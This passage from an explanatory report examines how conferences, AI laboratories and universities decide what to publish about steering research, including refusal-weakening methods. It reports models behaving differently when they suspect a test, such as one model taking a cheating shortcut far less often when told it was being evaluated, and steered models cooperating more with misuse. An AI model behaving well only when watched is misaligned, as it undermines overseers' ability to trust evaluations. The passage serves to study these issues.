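A zero-knowledge proof like Google's offers more, because it shows that a claim is true without revealing the secret. It would be hard to apply to steering, because researchers would have to prove something about many complete runs of a language model, and that the model's answers were dishonest or harmful, which is a matter of judgement. The software that checks the proof must also be sound. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that, two weeks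 after Google's proof, the security company produced a proof of an even better attack without any advance in quantum computing, by exploiting bugs in Google's code that let the program accept false claims. Google fixed the code, and its own result was unaffected.

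## How conferences review such papers

Conference reviewers are often the first people outside a project to assess its risks. Most of the relevant papers go to NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) or the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which share the ACL Rolling Review system. None of the four has separate ethics rules for interpretability, so a paper on weakening a model's refusals goes through the same ethics process as one on medical records.

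### From checklist to decision

NeurIPS review begins with a checklist, and the conference rejects any paper submitted without one. Authors answer yes, no or "n/a" to 16 questions and can add a sentence or two of justification. The most relevant questions for steering research cover possible harms, safeguards on risky releases, and reproducibility. Authors should point out any "direct path" from their work to a harmful application, but they don't have to do this for generic work, such as a better way to train neural networks. A steering method tested on refusals has such a path. The method may seem to lack one if it is tested on writing style, although a reader could quickly apply it to refusals.

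Any reviewer can flag a paper for ethics review, and so can the area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a group of submissions. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for the main track lists the categories of concern a reviewer can select. "Safety and security" is the obvious one for a paper on steering, and "Deception and harassment" might suit a paper on honesty. Flags are for doubtful cases, and a reviewer who sees a clear problem should take it straight to the area chair. One of the handbook's examples of a clear problem is a paper that doesn't discuss the dual-use implications of its method. The area chair can ask for the discussion in the final version or reject the paper.

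The ethics reviewers are volunteers who nominate themselves. In its call for them, NeurIPS (2026) asked each to take up to five papers, either during two weeks in July or in an emergency period that followed. It didn't ask for any particular expertise, although a reviewer who knows little about steering might not realise that withholding a vector gives little protection. Ethics reviewers comment on the risks and recommend mitigations, and the authors can reply. In its guidance for 2024, NeurIPS said that a paper "does not need to completely resolve the ethical risk".

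The ordinary reviewers and chairs decide whether to accept a paper, taking the ethics reviewers' comments into account. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper themselves. In extreme cases the program chairs, who run the selection for the whole conference, can reject a paper on ethical grounds even if its science is good. NeurIPS describes such rejections as rare and says it gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

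### What the other conferences look for

ICML's *Research Ethics* requires authors to discuss risks directly associated with their methods, but not to deal comprehensively with the risks of people applying general-purpose methods in "unforeseeable or speculative ways". Misuse of refusal steering is no longer speculative, because thousands of altered models have appeared on Hugging Face. An author who studies how models report their own errors could still claim the exemption, since there is no comparable record of misuse involving that behaviour.

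ICML has no category for flagging misuse of a model. Its example under "Privacy and Security" concerns personal data, so a reviewer worried about steering would probably choose "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact", whose example is weapons. The review form also offers "Other". ICML asks reviewers to choose a category to indicate what expertise the ethics reviewer should have.

For its 2027 conference, ICLR recommends that authors include an ethics statement of up to one page if they think their paper raises ethical questions. The suggested topics include "potentially harmful insights", the closest any of the four conferences comes to the idea of an information hazard. The statement is optional, so authors who see no hazard in their work need not write one.

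ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* defines a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of research on language technology, and notes that norms evolve. The standard is therefore relative to what other papers do. If most papers on refusal come with working code, releasing such code is within the norms, and a reviewer has less reason to object to the next release. The baseline drifts in the same way as in the marginal-risk debate.

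In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) tell ACL reviewers not to flag a paper for ethics review merely because its subject is sensitive or it lacks an ethics section. They want a specific concern, such as a failure to take precautions. This is sensible when reviewers are scarce, but it means someone has to recognise the danger of a steering result before an ethics reviewer will look at it.

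ACL's guidance is also inconsistent about whether an ethics review should cover misuse. ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* advises limiting the ethics chairs to issues in "the execution of the research", but later lists failure to consider harmful applications, which it calls dual use, among the issues an ethics reviewer may raise. Executing a steering experiment is usually harmless, since it involves a downloaded model and some test prompts. Nearly all the risk comes from what readers do afterwards, so a chair who followed the first recommendation strictly would find nothing to review.

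### How many papers are affected

ICLR has published unusually detailed figures, though they are several years old. In 2023 its program chairs went through 190 flagged papers, and the ethics committee discussed at least 20 of them in detail. ICLR accepted five on the condition that their authors address the committee's concerns. It accepted the others after clarification or rejected them on technical merit, so it seems that it rejected no paper on ethical grounds alone.

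A steering paper might not have reached the committee that year. The program chairs themselves handled concerns about technologies such as language models when there was "no deployment and no immediate harm". Research on a downloaded model fits that description because any harm would come later, through other people.

About 4 per cent of ACL submissions receive a full ethics review, normally from a single reviewer. *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* suggests planning for 5 per cent, but its recruitment formula provides enough reviewers for only 2 to 3 per cent, at an average of 2.5 papers each. If 4 per cent of papers needed a review, between a quarter and a half of them would have no reviewer unless people took on more. ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* gives a higher target for 2025 of at least 150 active reviewers.

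The chairs spend much of their time on false alarms. Alikhani and Prabhakaran report that a "huge majority" of flags arrive with no justification, or with a note such as "no ethical concerns". ACL asks its chairs to record how many papers they flag, review, accept conditionally and reject on ethical grounds, but its recommendations give only the 4 per cent figure. NeurIPS gives no counts in its 2026 handbook or its call for ethics reviewers. It also keeps ethics reviews private unless an accepted paper's authors choose to publish them, so outsiders can't easily see how it has handled steering papers.

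### Can authors withhold something without losing marks?

NeurIPS comes close to accepting safety as a reason for withholding code. It says in its checklist guidelines that papers "cannot be rejected simply for not including code", unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. It also accepts "no because the code is proprietary" as an answer. If a commercial reason is good enough, a safety reason ought to be too, but NeurIPS does not give one as an example.

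Authors still have to offer "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", such as detailed instructions or access for registered users, as long as other researchers can check the result. Under the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, every submission should include enough information to reproduce its results, and models with a "high risk for misuse or dual-use should be released with necessary safeguards", such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct before they get access.

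A reviewer who lowers a paper's score because its prompts are missing is still following the instructions, even if the authors had a good reason to leave them out. On the 2026 review form, a clear "accept" calls for good-to-excellent reproducibility, and "inadequate reproducibility" is among the sample reasons for rejection. NeurIPS also says in its reviewing guidelines that a superbly written paper gives an expert enough information to reproduce the results.

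ICML is stricter about code. It encourages authors to submit their code and warns in its author instructions that "easy availability of code will be taken into account" in decisions. The instructions contain no exception for safety. ICLR also encourages authors to submit code, and it recommends a paragraph on reproducibility. It asks for "transparent and reproducible" methods and results in its Code of Ethics, but doesn't say what happens when transparency conflicts with the duty to avoid harm, which is in the same document.

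Ethics reviewers at ACL can propose that authors withhold parts of their work. *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* includes a sample review of a system that could reveal people's sexual orientation, in which the reviewer concludes that the best the authors can do is promise not to release their model, data and code. But ACL Rolling Review also has authors complete a checklist that covers reproducibility. An ethics reviewer might ask for code to be withheld while a technical reviewer marks the paper down for its absence, and whoever makes the final decision would have to choose between them.

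Authors may withhold an artefact at any of the four conferences, but none promises that doing so on safety grounds won't count against the paper. A steering vector is easy to rebuild, so withholding it satisfies NeurIPS but protects very little. Keeping the method secret would protect much more, but the paper would then fail the reproducibility requirement.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* proposes resolving the conflict by linking the strength of a claim to who can check it. Authors who publish their material could make ordinary scientific claims. If they showed it only to a confidential panel, they could make strong but qualified claims. If they showed it to nobody, they could mention the result as context but couldn't base the paper on it. Accepted papers would carry a label showing which of the three cases applied.

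The panel would have five to seven members from universities and government AI safety institutes, and would review at most five papers a year at first. NeurIPS has neither the secure systems nor the legal agreements for this, so the proposal relies on outside institutes to host the reviews. It is meant for claims that a highly capable model is safe enough. Most steering papers study small models and would fall outside it, though a paper that tested a model for strategic deception would be covered whatever the model's size. The first stage needs no panel, since authors would only list their safety claims and justify what they withhold. This stage could be extended to steering papers with little extra work, and would give reviewers a stated safety reason to weigh against the missing material.

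### Showing the material only to reviewers

A detail that authors withhold from a paper but show to reviewers in confidence may become public after acceptance. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to share submitted code or use it for anything else, but it expects authors to provide public links once a paper is accepted. ICML makes the supplementary files of accepted papers public as first submitted, so a steering vector uploaded there for reviewers will become public if the paper is accepted.

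ICLR gives authors the clearest way to share code privately during review. They can post a link in a comment that only the reviewers and area chairs can read, whereas code they upload with the paper or link to in its text becomes public.

Sharing sensitive material with reviewers as a supplement gives weaker protection than the vetted access that some researchers offer, because reviewers are anonymous and authors can't choose or check them. Reviewers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR also don't have to read supplementary material, so a team could risk a leak without anyone verifying its work.

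### Duties that assume someone can fix the problem

Some conference rules come from computer security, where a flawed system usually has an owner who can repair it. NeurIPS tells authors who expose a vulnerability to follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owners. ICLR asks researchers to report a system's potential problems to the appropriate parties, including anyone who may deploy it. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* says that a new adversarial attack should come with defences or other mitigations, "as is standard in computer security". Not all of these duties apply equally to a team that has learned to weaken a safety behaviour in an open-weight model.

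| Duty | Applied to a steering paper on an open-weight model |
|---|---|
| Discuss possible misuse | Applies in full |
| Put safeguards on risky releases | Covers an altered copy of the model, but a vector or code is not a model |
| Follow the owner's disclosure procedure | The developer can improve its next model but cannot repair downloaded copies |
| Tell anyone who may deploy the system | Anyone may deploy it, so a complete warning would have to be public |
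| Offer a defence with a new attack | Possible, but the defence reaches only people who choose to install it |
| Let others reproduce the result | Applies in full, and conflicts with withholding the method |

The gap in the second row matters most in practice. The NeurIPS rule on safeguards is written for models and also mentions datasets scraped from the internet. A team that posts an altered model therefore has to consider restricting access to it, but a team that posts only a vector could fairly answer "n/a", even though the vector turns a model everyone already has into much the same thing. NeurIPS could close the gap by extending the rule to anything that changes a released model's safety behaviour.

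USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, examines these matters more directly. In 2025 it began requiring every paper to discuss its ethics and its compliance with the conference's open-science policy. Authors have to consider who could be harmed by the research and its publication, and if they have found a vulnerability, they should explain how they are disclosing it to the people affected. They share their artefacts by default and have to justify any exceptions. A team working on steering would therefore have to justify in the paper both what it discloses and what it withholds, whereas a sentence in the checklist might be enough at NeurIPS. The USENIX rules work best when there is a vendor to notify, but the duty to consider everyone affected applies even when there isn't one.

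### Do impact statements change what authors do?

NeurIPS introduced a compulsory broader impact statement in 2020. It no longer requires a separate section, and authors can discuss harms anywhere in the paper. Each ICML paper has an impact statement, which doesn't count towards the page limit, according to ICML's call for papers.

There is little evidence about whether such statements change what researchers do. Research on the 2020 statements has mostly analysed their text, and a thoughtful statement may describe a decision that its authors had already made. ICLR's five conditional acceptances are better evidence of influence, since those authors had to address the ethics committee's concerns and suggestions before publication. But they might have done so just by rewriting a passage, and ICLR does not say whether any of them changed what they released.

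The 2024 refusal study's statement about risk was more candid in the conference version than in the earlier forum post. It isn't known whether reviewers prompted the change, and the method was already public. A conference could test the effect of its own rules by asking authors at submission what they plan to release, then comparing their answers with what they have released a year later. Requiring a full statement from only some authors, chosen at random, would make this a better test.

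### What a preprint leaves for the conference to do

This review comes too late if the authors have already posted the paper online. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR all allow preprints. ACL used to have an embargo period, which ACL Rolling Review says it has replaced with other measures to encourage anonymity. The conferences' preprint rules are mainly concerned with keeping reviewers from discovering who wrote a paper, and do not deal with dangerous content.

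Authors had to submit papers to ICLR 2027 by 16 September 2026 and will get decisions on 9 December, twelve weeks later. Readers of a preprint can use its method throughout that time, as they did with the 2024 refusal method.

ICLR makes submissions public, and they stay online even if they are withdrawn after the deadline or rejected. An author who realises during review that a result is too dangerous to share therefore can't take it back. ICML keeps submissions private during review and publishes only those it accepts, and NeurIPS lets authors decide whether to make their rejected papers public. ICML and NeurIPS are much safer places to get reviewers' opinions for a team that is unsure about a result and has not posted a preprint.

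Once a preprint is online, a conference can still ask for a more honest account of the risks, or discourage authors from adding code and a trained vector to a paper that so far contains only a description. It can also withhold its approval, which matters to researchers' careers. NeurIPS reserves the right to investigate after publication, revoke a paper's published status and inform the authors' institutions. These penalties might make other authors more careful, but they don't remove the copies people have already downloaded. To prevent a harmful release, someone has to review the work before the preprint goes online, when usually only the authors, their employer and perhaps their funder know about it.

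## How AI laboratories decide what to release

An AI company can stop its own researchers' findings from being released before a preprint exists. Its reviewers usually know the work well and can test whether a finding matters for the company's closed models. They also have a reason to protect their employer. A paper about a safety behaviour might help attackers, help competitors or embarrass the company, and if the paper is withheld, outsiders can't tell which of these worried the company.

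### What the laboratories have made public

Anthropic has said that it decides case by case whether to publish research and treats no area as automatically safe. It weighs the expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and has a formal information hazard review for difficult cases. Little else about that review appears to be public, including who carries it out and how often it stops a release. Like the 2023 publication criteria, Anthropic's test is about capabilities and does not obviously cover misuse.

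Anthropic's interpretability team publishes some early results as collections of informal notes, and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. In one such collection, *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported that a single internal feature explained much of a closed model's tendency to give wrong answers to users who hinted at harmful plans. Results published this way reach other specialists quickly, but without first going through conference reviewers, who might have asked about misuse. The risk was small in this case because customers cannot alter a closed model's activations.

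OpenAI appears to have no published policy on releasing interpretability findings. Its approach to release is visible mainly in individual decisions about whole models, such as the staged release of GPT-2 and the worst-case tests of gpt-oss. The UK AI Security Institute, a government laboratory that tests companies' models, does not seem to have published a policy on interpretability findings either. It has no product to sell, but it has other reasons to withhold findings, because it depends on companies for access to closed models and has to consider national security.

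Most of what outsiders know about Google DeepMind's process comes from the press. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the Financial Times reported stricter vetting and more bureaucracy in April 2025, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists. The changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. In a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), one researcher said they could not imagine the company now releasing the transformer papers, which introduced the design behind today's language models.

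Much depends on what counts as strategic. An account of how Gemini, Google's main model, represents refusals could be classed as safety research or as valuable knowledge about Gemini. Google's interpretability team has still been able to publish. Eight months after the reports, its long public post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained a major change in the team's research strategy. But readers cannot tell from published work how much Google held back.

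### Conjecture's written rule

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is much more specific. Conjecture, a small company working on AI alignment, wrote the rules for its own staff and published them partly so that others could hold it to them. The policy assigned every project to one of three levels.

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to move down a level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Every project member and the coordinator agree |
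| Private | Members of stated groups, such as Conjecture's staff | Every project member agrees, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nothing further |

Connor Leahy, the chief executive, was the coordinator and had access to every secret and private project. Anyone could ask for a project to start as secret, and Leahy had to justify refusing. Projects that could conceivably improve AI capabilities started as secret by default. Staff who deliberately leaked a secret would lose their jobs. Leahy would normally judge whether a leak was deliberate, but a colleague would decide if he was the suspect.

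Conjecture kept the lists short because every extra person makes a leak more likely. Each extra person also makes a secret harder to publish, because the decision must be unanimous. If eight project members each had an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing to publish, they would all agree only 43 per cent of the time, and the trusted outsiders would still have to approve. Such a strict rule is a reasonable way to prevent leaks, but it would also delay a warning that other developers needed.

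Conjecture's policy covers only information that could speed up artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. It would not cover a method for weakening refusals unless the method also helped someone build a stronger model. The policy also excludes information that is merely bad publicity, more explicitly than most secrecy rules do, so a manager could not properly use it to hide an embarrassing result.

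The document dates from the start of a trial. Conjecture was still inviting people to serve as trusted outsiders, and it planned to write better guidelines after some months and review the policy every quarter. The published text is therefore evidence of what the company intended, but not of whether the rules worked. One rule required staff to share secret and private information by word of mouth where possible, which would have made it hard to find out later whether the rules had worked.

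### Steering experiments in system cards

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities, its behaviour in tests and its safeguards. No conference reviews the card, and the developer chooses most of its contents and decides when to publish it. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that 60 British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety pledges by delaying the safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

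Two of Anthropic's system cards from 2026 describe steering experiments on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, its behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Anthropic's researchers therefore looked for internal signals linked to this recognition, weakened them by steering, and repeated the tests. They also steered with vectors unrelated to testing, to check whether any disturbance would change the model's behaviour.

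In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports a moderate rise in misaligned behaviour, behaviour its developers did not want, when the model was steered. Most of the rise came from greater cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. The steered model behaved worse than two earlier, unsteered Claude models but better than another. Bad behaviour stayed near zero in separate tests for blackmail, sabotage of research, deception and flattery.

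Anthropic offers two explanations for the rise. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to assist misuse in ordinary conversations than in tests, or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be suspicious of real criminals too. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because steering reduces the suspicion in both cases. In the blackmail test, the model almost stopped mentioning evaluation after steering, but researchers using a tool that translates activations into words still found frequent signs that it was aware of being evaluated. Nobody has therefore seen how Opus 4.6 behaves in that scenario when it believes the situation is real.

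The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a similar experiment on an early version of that model. Anthropic again found more cooperation with misuse and only limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. The steered model still behaved better than unsteered Opus 4.6. In ordinary tests of Mythos Preview, 7.6 per cent of turns showed evaluation awareness and another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's internal programming use, the figure was roughly 0.3 per cent. The difference suggests that the detections aren't merely random errors, though Anthropic warns that false alarms may be more common in high-stakes conversations.

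Both cards explain how the researchers built the vectors, how strongly they steered and what controls they used. They also show the results in charts with margins of error. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic printed the pair of prompts behind the vector with the largest effect, and took others from a public paper by Hua and colleagues. For Mythos Preview, it described three sets of prompts by theme without printing any. Neither section includes the vectors or the code.

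Withholding the vectors does little harm to science, because nobody outside Anthropic can apply them to Claude. Withholding the prompts does more, because researchers could try them on open-weight models. Attackers could too, which might be a safety reason for leaving the prompts out, but Anthropic does not give that reason there, and it had published similar prompts for Opus 4.6. Perhaps there were too many to print, because an automated process wrote them.

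Without the data, outsiders have difficulty resolving even a small ambiguity. Anthropic writes that all three Mythos Preview vectors increased misaligned behaviour, then that "the other" vectors had more modest effects or none, without naming the exception. The second statement also appears in the Opus 4.6 card, where it makes sense because one vector stood out, so it looks like text left over from that card. Readers have to work out from the bar charts which statement is correct.

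An experiment in one card may not be repeated in the next. In the card for Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5, Anthropic introduced more detailed measurements of evaluation awareness, and by November it was reporting higher rates. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that such awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's test transcripts, compared with 32 per cent for Opus 5. The earlier steering experiments had tried to measure how much this awareness changed a model's behaviour, and in which direction, but cheema found little or no such estimate for Mythos 5.2.

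### How much outsiders can check

Outsiders can study part of the question by prompting alone. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task measured AI behaviour. Its predecessor's rate hardly changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The numbers are tentative, because the work took a couple of days and used one task and one added sentence, which peralice picked as the most telling change from earlier tests. They suggest, however, that Fable 5.2's good behaviour can depend on whether it expects a test. Prompting can tell a model that it is being tested, but detecting a suspicion that the model doesn't state takes white-box access.

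Another option is to repeat a laboratory's experiment on other models. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether models notice when someone inserts a concept into their activations. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, ran similar experiments on a wide range of models and published the code and data. The results were messy, and simpler explanations accounted for much of what had looked like self-knowledge. Shiller could not examine the strongest candidates for self-knowledge, which are closed models, and argues that researchers with special access now have to show that their models are different. This demand is fair, but outsiders cannot enforce it.

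Competitors have much the same difficulty. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which investigates risks from AI models, talks to company researchers who read one another's system cards for practical ideas. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that the cards seldom contain enough detail to be as useful as they could be. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers can form their own judgement. METR has not fully managed this itself. In a report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it described its methods but withheld its prompts and code. Cotra names limited staff time and redactions to protect intellectual property as obstacles.

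*The Missing Feedback Loop in AI Safety Research* (Necula, 2026) makes the more modest proposal that laboratories routinely report what happens when they try an outside researcher's method on a closed model. Such a report can be short, as the Opus 4.6 card shows. Anthropic built two of its vectors from Hua and colleagues' prompts and reported that both had much smaller effects than the vector that contrasted a test with an ordinary conversation. This is useful to anyone planning to build on Hua and colleagues' work, and it reveals nothing that would help an attacker.

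### Full publication on open-weight models

Laboratories publish much more when the model is open-weight. One example is the tool that translates activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a version made from two copies of a language model. One copy describes an activation in writing, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about what the model was computing. Because training does not directly reward true descriptions, the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

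Anthropic used the tool to audit Opus 4.6 before release, and published the tool's training code along with versions trained for popular open models. Anyone can therefore look for cases where the tool produces a plausible description of something that isn't there, but people outside Anthropic can't check whether this happened in the Opus 4.6 audit because they would need the model's activations.

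Fellows and staff at Anthropic went further in November 2026 with a study conducted on open-weight models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied neurons, the individual units inside a model's layers. When a neuron is active, it changes the activation that passes through the model:

h′ = h + aw

Here a is how active the neuron is on the current text, and w is a fixed list of numbers stored in the model's parameters. The formula has the same form as the one for steering, with w in place of the steering vector. Researchers who find a neuron that promotes a behaviour can use its w to steer without collecting example texts.

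Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by looking at the passages that activate them and what they add to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering. They also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model.

This changes what authors could withhold. A conventional steering vector is a new file that its makers can keep private, but everyone who downloads an open-weight model already has every w. Authors could withhold only their knowledge of which neuron does what. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the layer and number of a harmless neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name John in two unrelated contexts. The model has about 460,000 neurons of this type,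 few enough for software to search them all, so withholding the number of a more dangerous one would only briefly delay someone looking for it.

Some developers try to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge before releasing it, but Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This finding could help attackers, but it could also help developers decide whether to release a model that they can't recall afterward. The tests used publicly available models and a public set of questions about cybersecurity, so other researchers can check the finding before developers rely on it.

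| Work | Model | What readers received | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 card | Closed | Method, some prompts, controls, charts | Whether the method works on other models |
| Mythos Preview card | Closed | Method, themes of the prompts, controls, charts | Whether similar prompts work on other models |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Both | Method, training code, trained tools for open models | The tool, but not what it found in Claude |
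| Shone and Dunlap | Open-weight | Method and results on downloadable models | The findings themselves |

If fear of misuse alone decided what laboratories published, they would probably publish less about open-weight models than about closed ones, because open-weight models are easier to misuse and harder to repair. They publish more partly because the open models in these studies tend to be small, so misusing them does less harm. Also, fully checking a closed model would require access to its parameters. Companies guard these for commercial and safety reasons, since a competitor could copy the model and a thief could remove its safeguards.

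### Telling safety reasons from commercial ones

Researchers told the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. It is hard to think of a safety reason for hiding that a model did badly in a comparison, but a paper on a competitor's weaknesses might reasonably wait until the competitor has fixed them.

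In capabilities research, the two motives often lead to the same decision. Conjecture's list of information hazards starts with code that trains networks faster, which any company would also keep secret for profit. The motives lead to different decisions more often in research on safety behaviours. A vector that makes a model less honest is of little use to a competitor, but a paper about it could badly embarrass the developer.

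Who gets to see the withheld part of a result can suggest whether a company is worried about misuse or competition. Another leading laboratory's safety team could probably find the same vector by itself, so concern about misuse gives the company little reason to exclude that team. If the company is worried about competition, it would exclude that team first, but might be happy to show the result to a university. This evidence is imperfect because lawyers may object to sharing anything with a competitor.

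When a restriction ends and what it covers can also indicate why a laboratory imposed it. Secrecy for safety should end when a repair is ready or the danger has passed, even if that is after two weeks. A fixed six-month embargo on strategic papers fits a company protecting its lead better. Attackers need the method, so a laboratory that publishes the method but withholds an unfavourable score is not protecting anyone from misuse.

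The best evidence would be a record of the papers the company stopped as well as those it released. Suppose an outside auditor reads 40 proposed papers in confidence and judges that they carry similar risks of misuse. Half make the company's models look good and half make them look bad. The company released 18 of the 20 flattering papers and 9 of the 20 unflattering ones. If it had ignored how the papers made its models look, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. The auditor should rate the risks before learning which papers the company released, or the ratings might follow the decisions. The unflattering papers might also have been weaker science, so somebody would have to judge their quality without knowing the decisions either.

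An audit like this would require the company to record each decision and its reasons at the time, as Navaie's committee would have to, and to let someone else read the record. The company would not have to publish any withheld papers. None of the laboratories discussed here appears to publish even the number of papers it has withheld.

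## University committees and government rules on dual-use research

Universities do not sell models, and many already have an ethics committee that can stop a project before it starts. In the United States, this committee is the institutional review board, which protects research participants by considering matters such as privacy, physical harm and payment. Its rules come from a federal regulation called the Common Rule.

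A typical steering experiment involves only a model and some prompts, so it has no human subjects for an institutional review board to protect. The Stanford Daily reported in 2023 that these boards largely left AI out of their reviews for this reason.

Adding human participants to a study would require the board's review, but the board still would not consider misuse. If a team tested its paper's marginal risk on volunteers, the board would review how the team treated them, not whether the paper will help attackers. Under the Common Rule, a board should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The passage appears in Stanford Ethics and Society Review's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, the guidance for a second committee that Stanford created to fill this gap.

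### Stanford's condition on funding

Stanford's second committee, which dates from 2020, considers harms that research could cause to society after it leaves the laboratory. The committee can enforce its review because researchers who win a grant from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI cannot receive the money until they complete it. The guidance lists a computer scientist, a political scientist, a bioethicist and a professor of ethics in society as the committee's chairs.

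The Stanford Ethics and Society Review asks applicants to add a statement of about a page to their proposal. For each risk, they describe the harm, state a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce it, and commit to a specific step in their own project. The funding institute first judges the proposals on academic merit and sends the review panel those it would like to fund. Panel members, who are meant to act as "a coach, not a reviewer", read each proposal with its statement, then send comments or arrange a conversation. If the panel and the researchers cannot agree, the institute's leaders decide.

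The guidance's list of common risks includes dual use. The example is a sensing algorithm that an employer or an authoritarian government might use for surveillance. To reduce that risk, its designers could commit to keeping all data on the user's device.

The team in the invented bookkeeping case could use the same format. The risk would be that an operator hides problems from clients. The team might propose the principle that researchers tell a model's developer about a way to weaken a safety behaviour before publishing it. It could then commit to sending that report and to testing whether a written instruction does the same damage.

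The guidance gives the number of proposals as more than 70 in one passage and more than 40 in another, which is probably an older figure. It does not include the number that the panel sent back for changes. According to *ESR* (2021), a study of the scheme, dual use was among the four issues the panel raised most often. In surveys and interviews, 58 per cent of the researchers felt that the review had influenced their project's design, and all of them were willing to submit projects again. They also wanted more help thinking through the issues. Willingness to submit again is weak evidence when a grant depends on it, and the 58 per cent figure does not show what the researchers changed. Because the guidance is undated, it is unclear whether the condition still applied in late 2026.

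Review at the funding stage is particularly weak for interpretability research because applicants have to guess what they will find, and an important result may be unplanned, as in the 2024 refusal study. Stanford's guidance does not describe a second review once results are in, when a steering team would most need one. Making review a condition of funding also does little to constrain steering research, which is often cheap enough to do without the grant.

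### Two papers on bird flu

A dispute over bird flu research did much to shape US government rules on dual-use research. By May 2012, the H5N1 strain had killed 357 of the 604 people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. Two groups with US government funding separately produced altered versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a stand-in for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, submitted his paper to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier, who led the group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, submitted his to *Science* (Gottron and Shea, 2012, *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*).

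In autumn 2011 the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, to assess both papers. The board unanimously advised the journals to print the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members later called this recommendation unprecedented for the life sciences.

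The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the work, announced the advice on 20 December. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) describes the recommendations as non-binding, and the government had no authority over the journals in any case. In the statement, NIH also promised that the government would find a secure way to give the missing details to people who legitimately needed them.

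Both journals agreed to wait, and in January 2012 the researchers paused some of their experiments for 60 days. On 16 and 17 February the World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting of 22 participants in Geneva, who read the full and shortened papers under tight security. The meeting's report, which the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council reprinted in *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), lists what a system of limited access would have to settle:

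- who would qualify for the details
- which organisation would decide
- how the details could reach recipients securely
- whether they would stay confidential

The participants could not see how to set up such a system quickly, given how complex national and international law is. According to the report, a knowledgeable scientist could also work out the missing details without much difficulty, because the methods were not new. The group agreed that removing details from these two papers was not workable. It preferred to publish them in full, after a safety review and once there was a plan for explaining the work to the public.

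The board met again on 29 and 30 March, this time with revised papers, clarifications from the researchers, unpublished data about the virus in the wild and a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote for publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

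The majority no longer thought either paper would make misuse possible in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They thought the details could help health authorities recognise threatening strains, and that withholding them might damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could be used directly to cause harm. They also doubted that the details would soon be of much use to existing surveillance.

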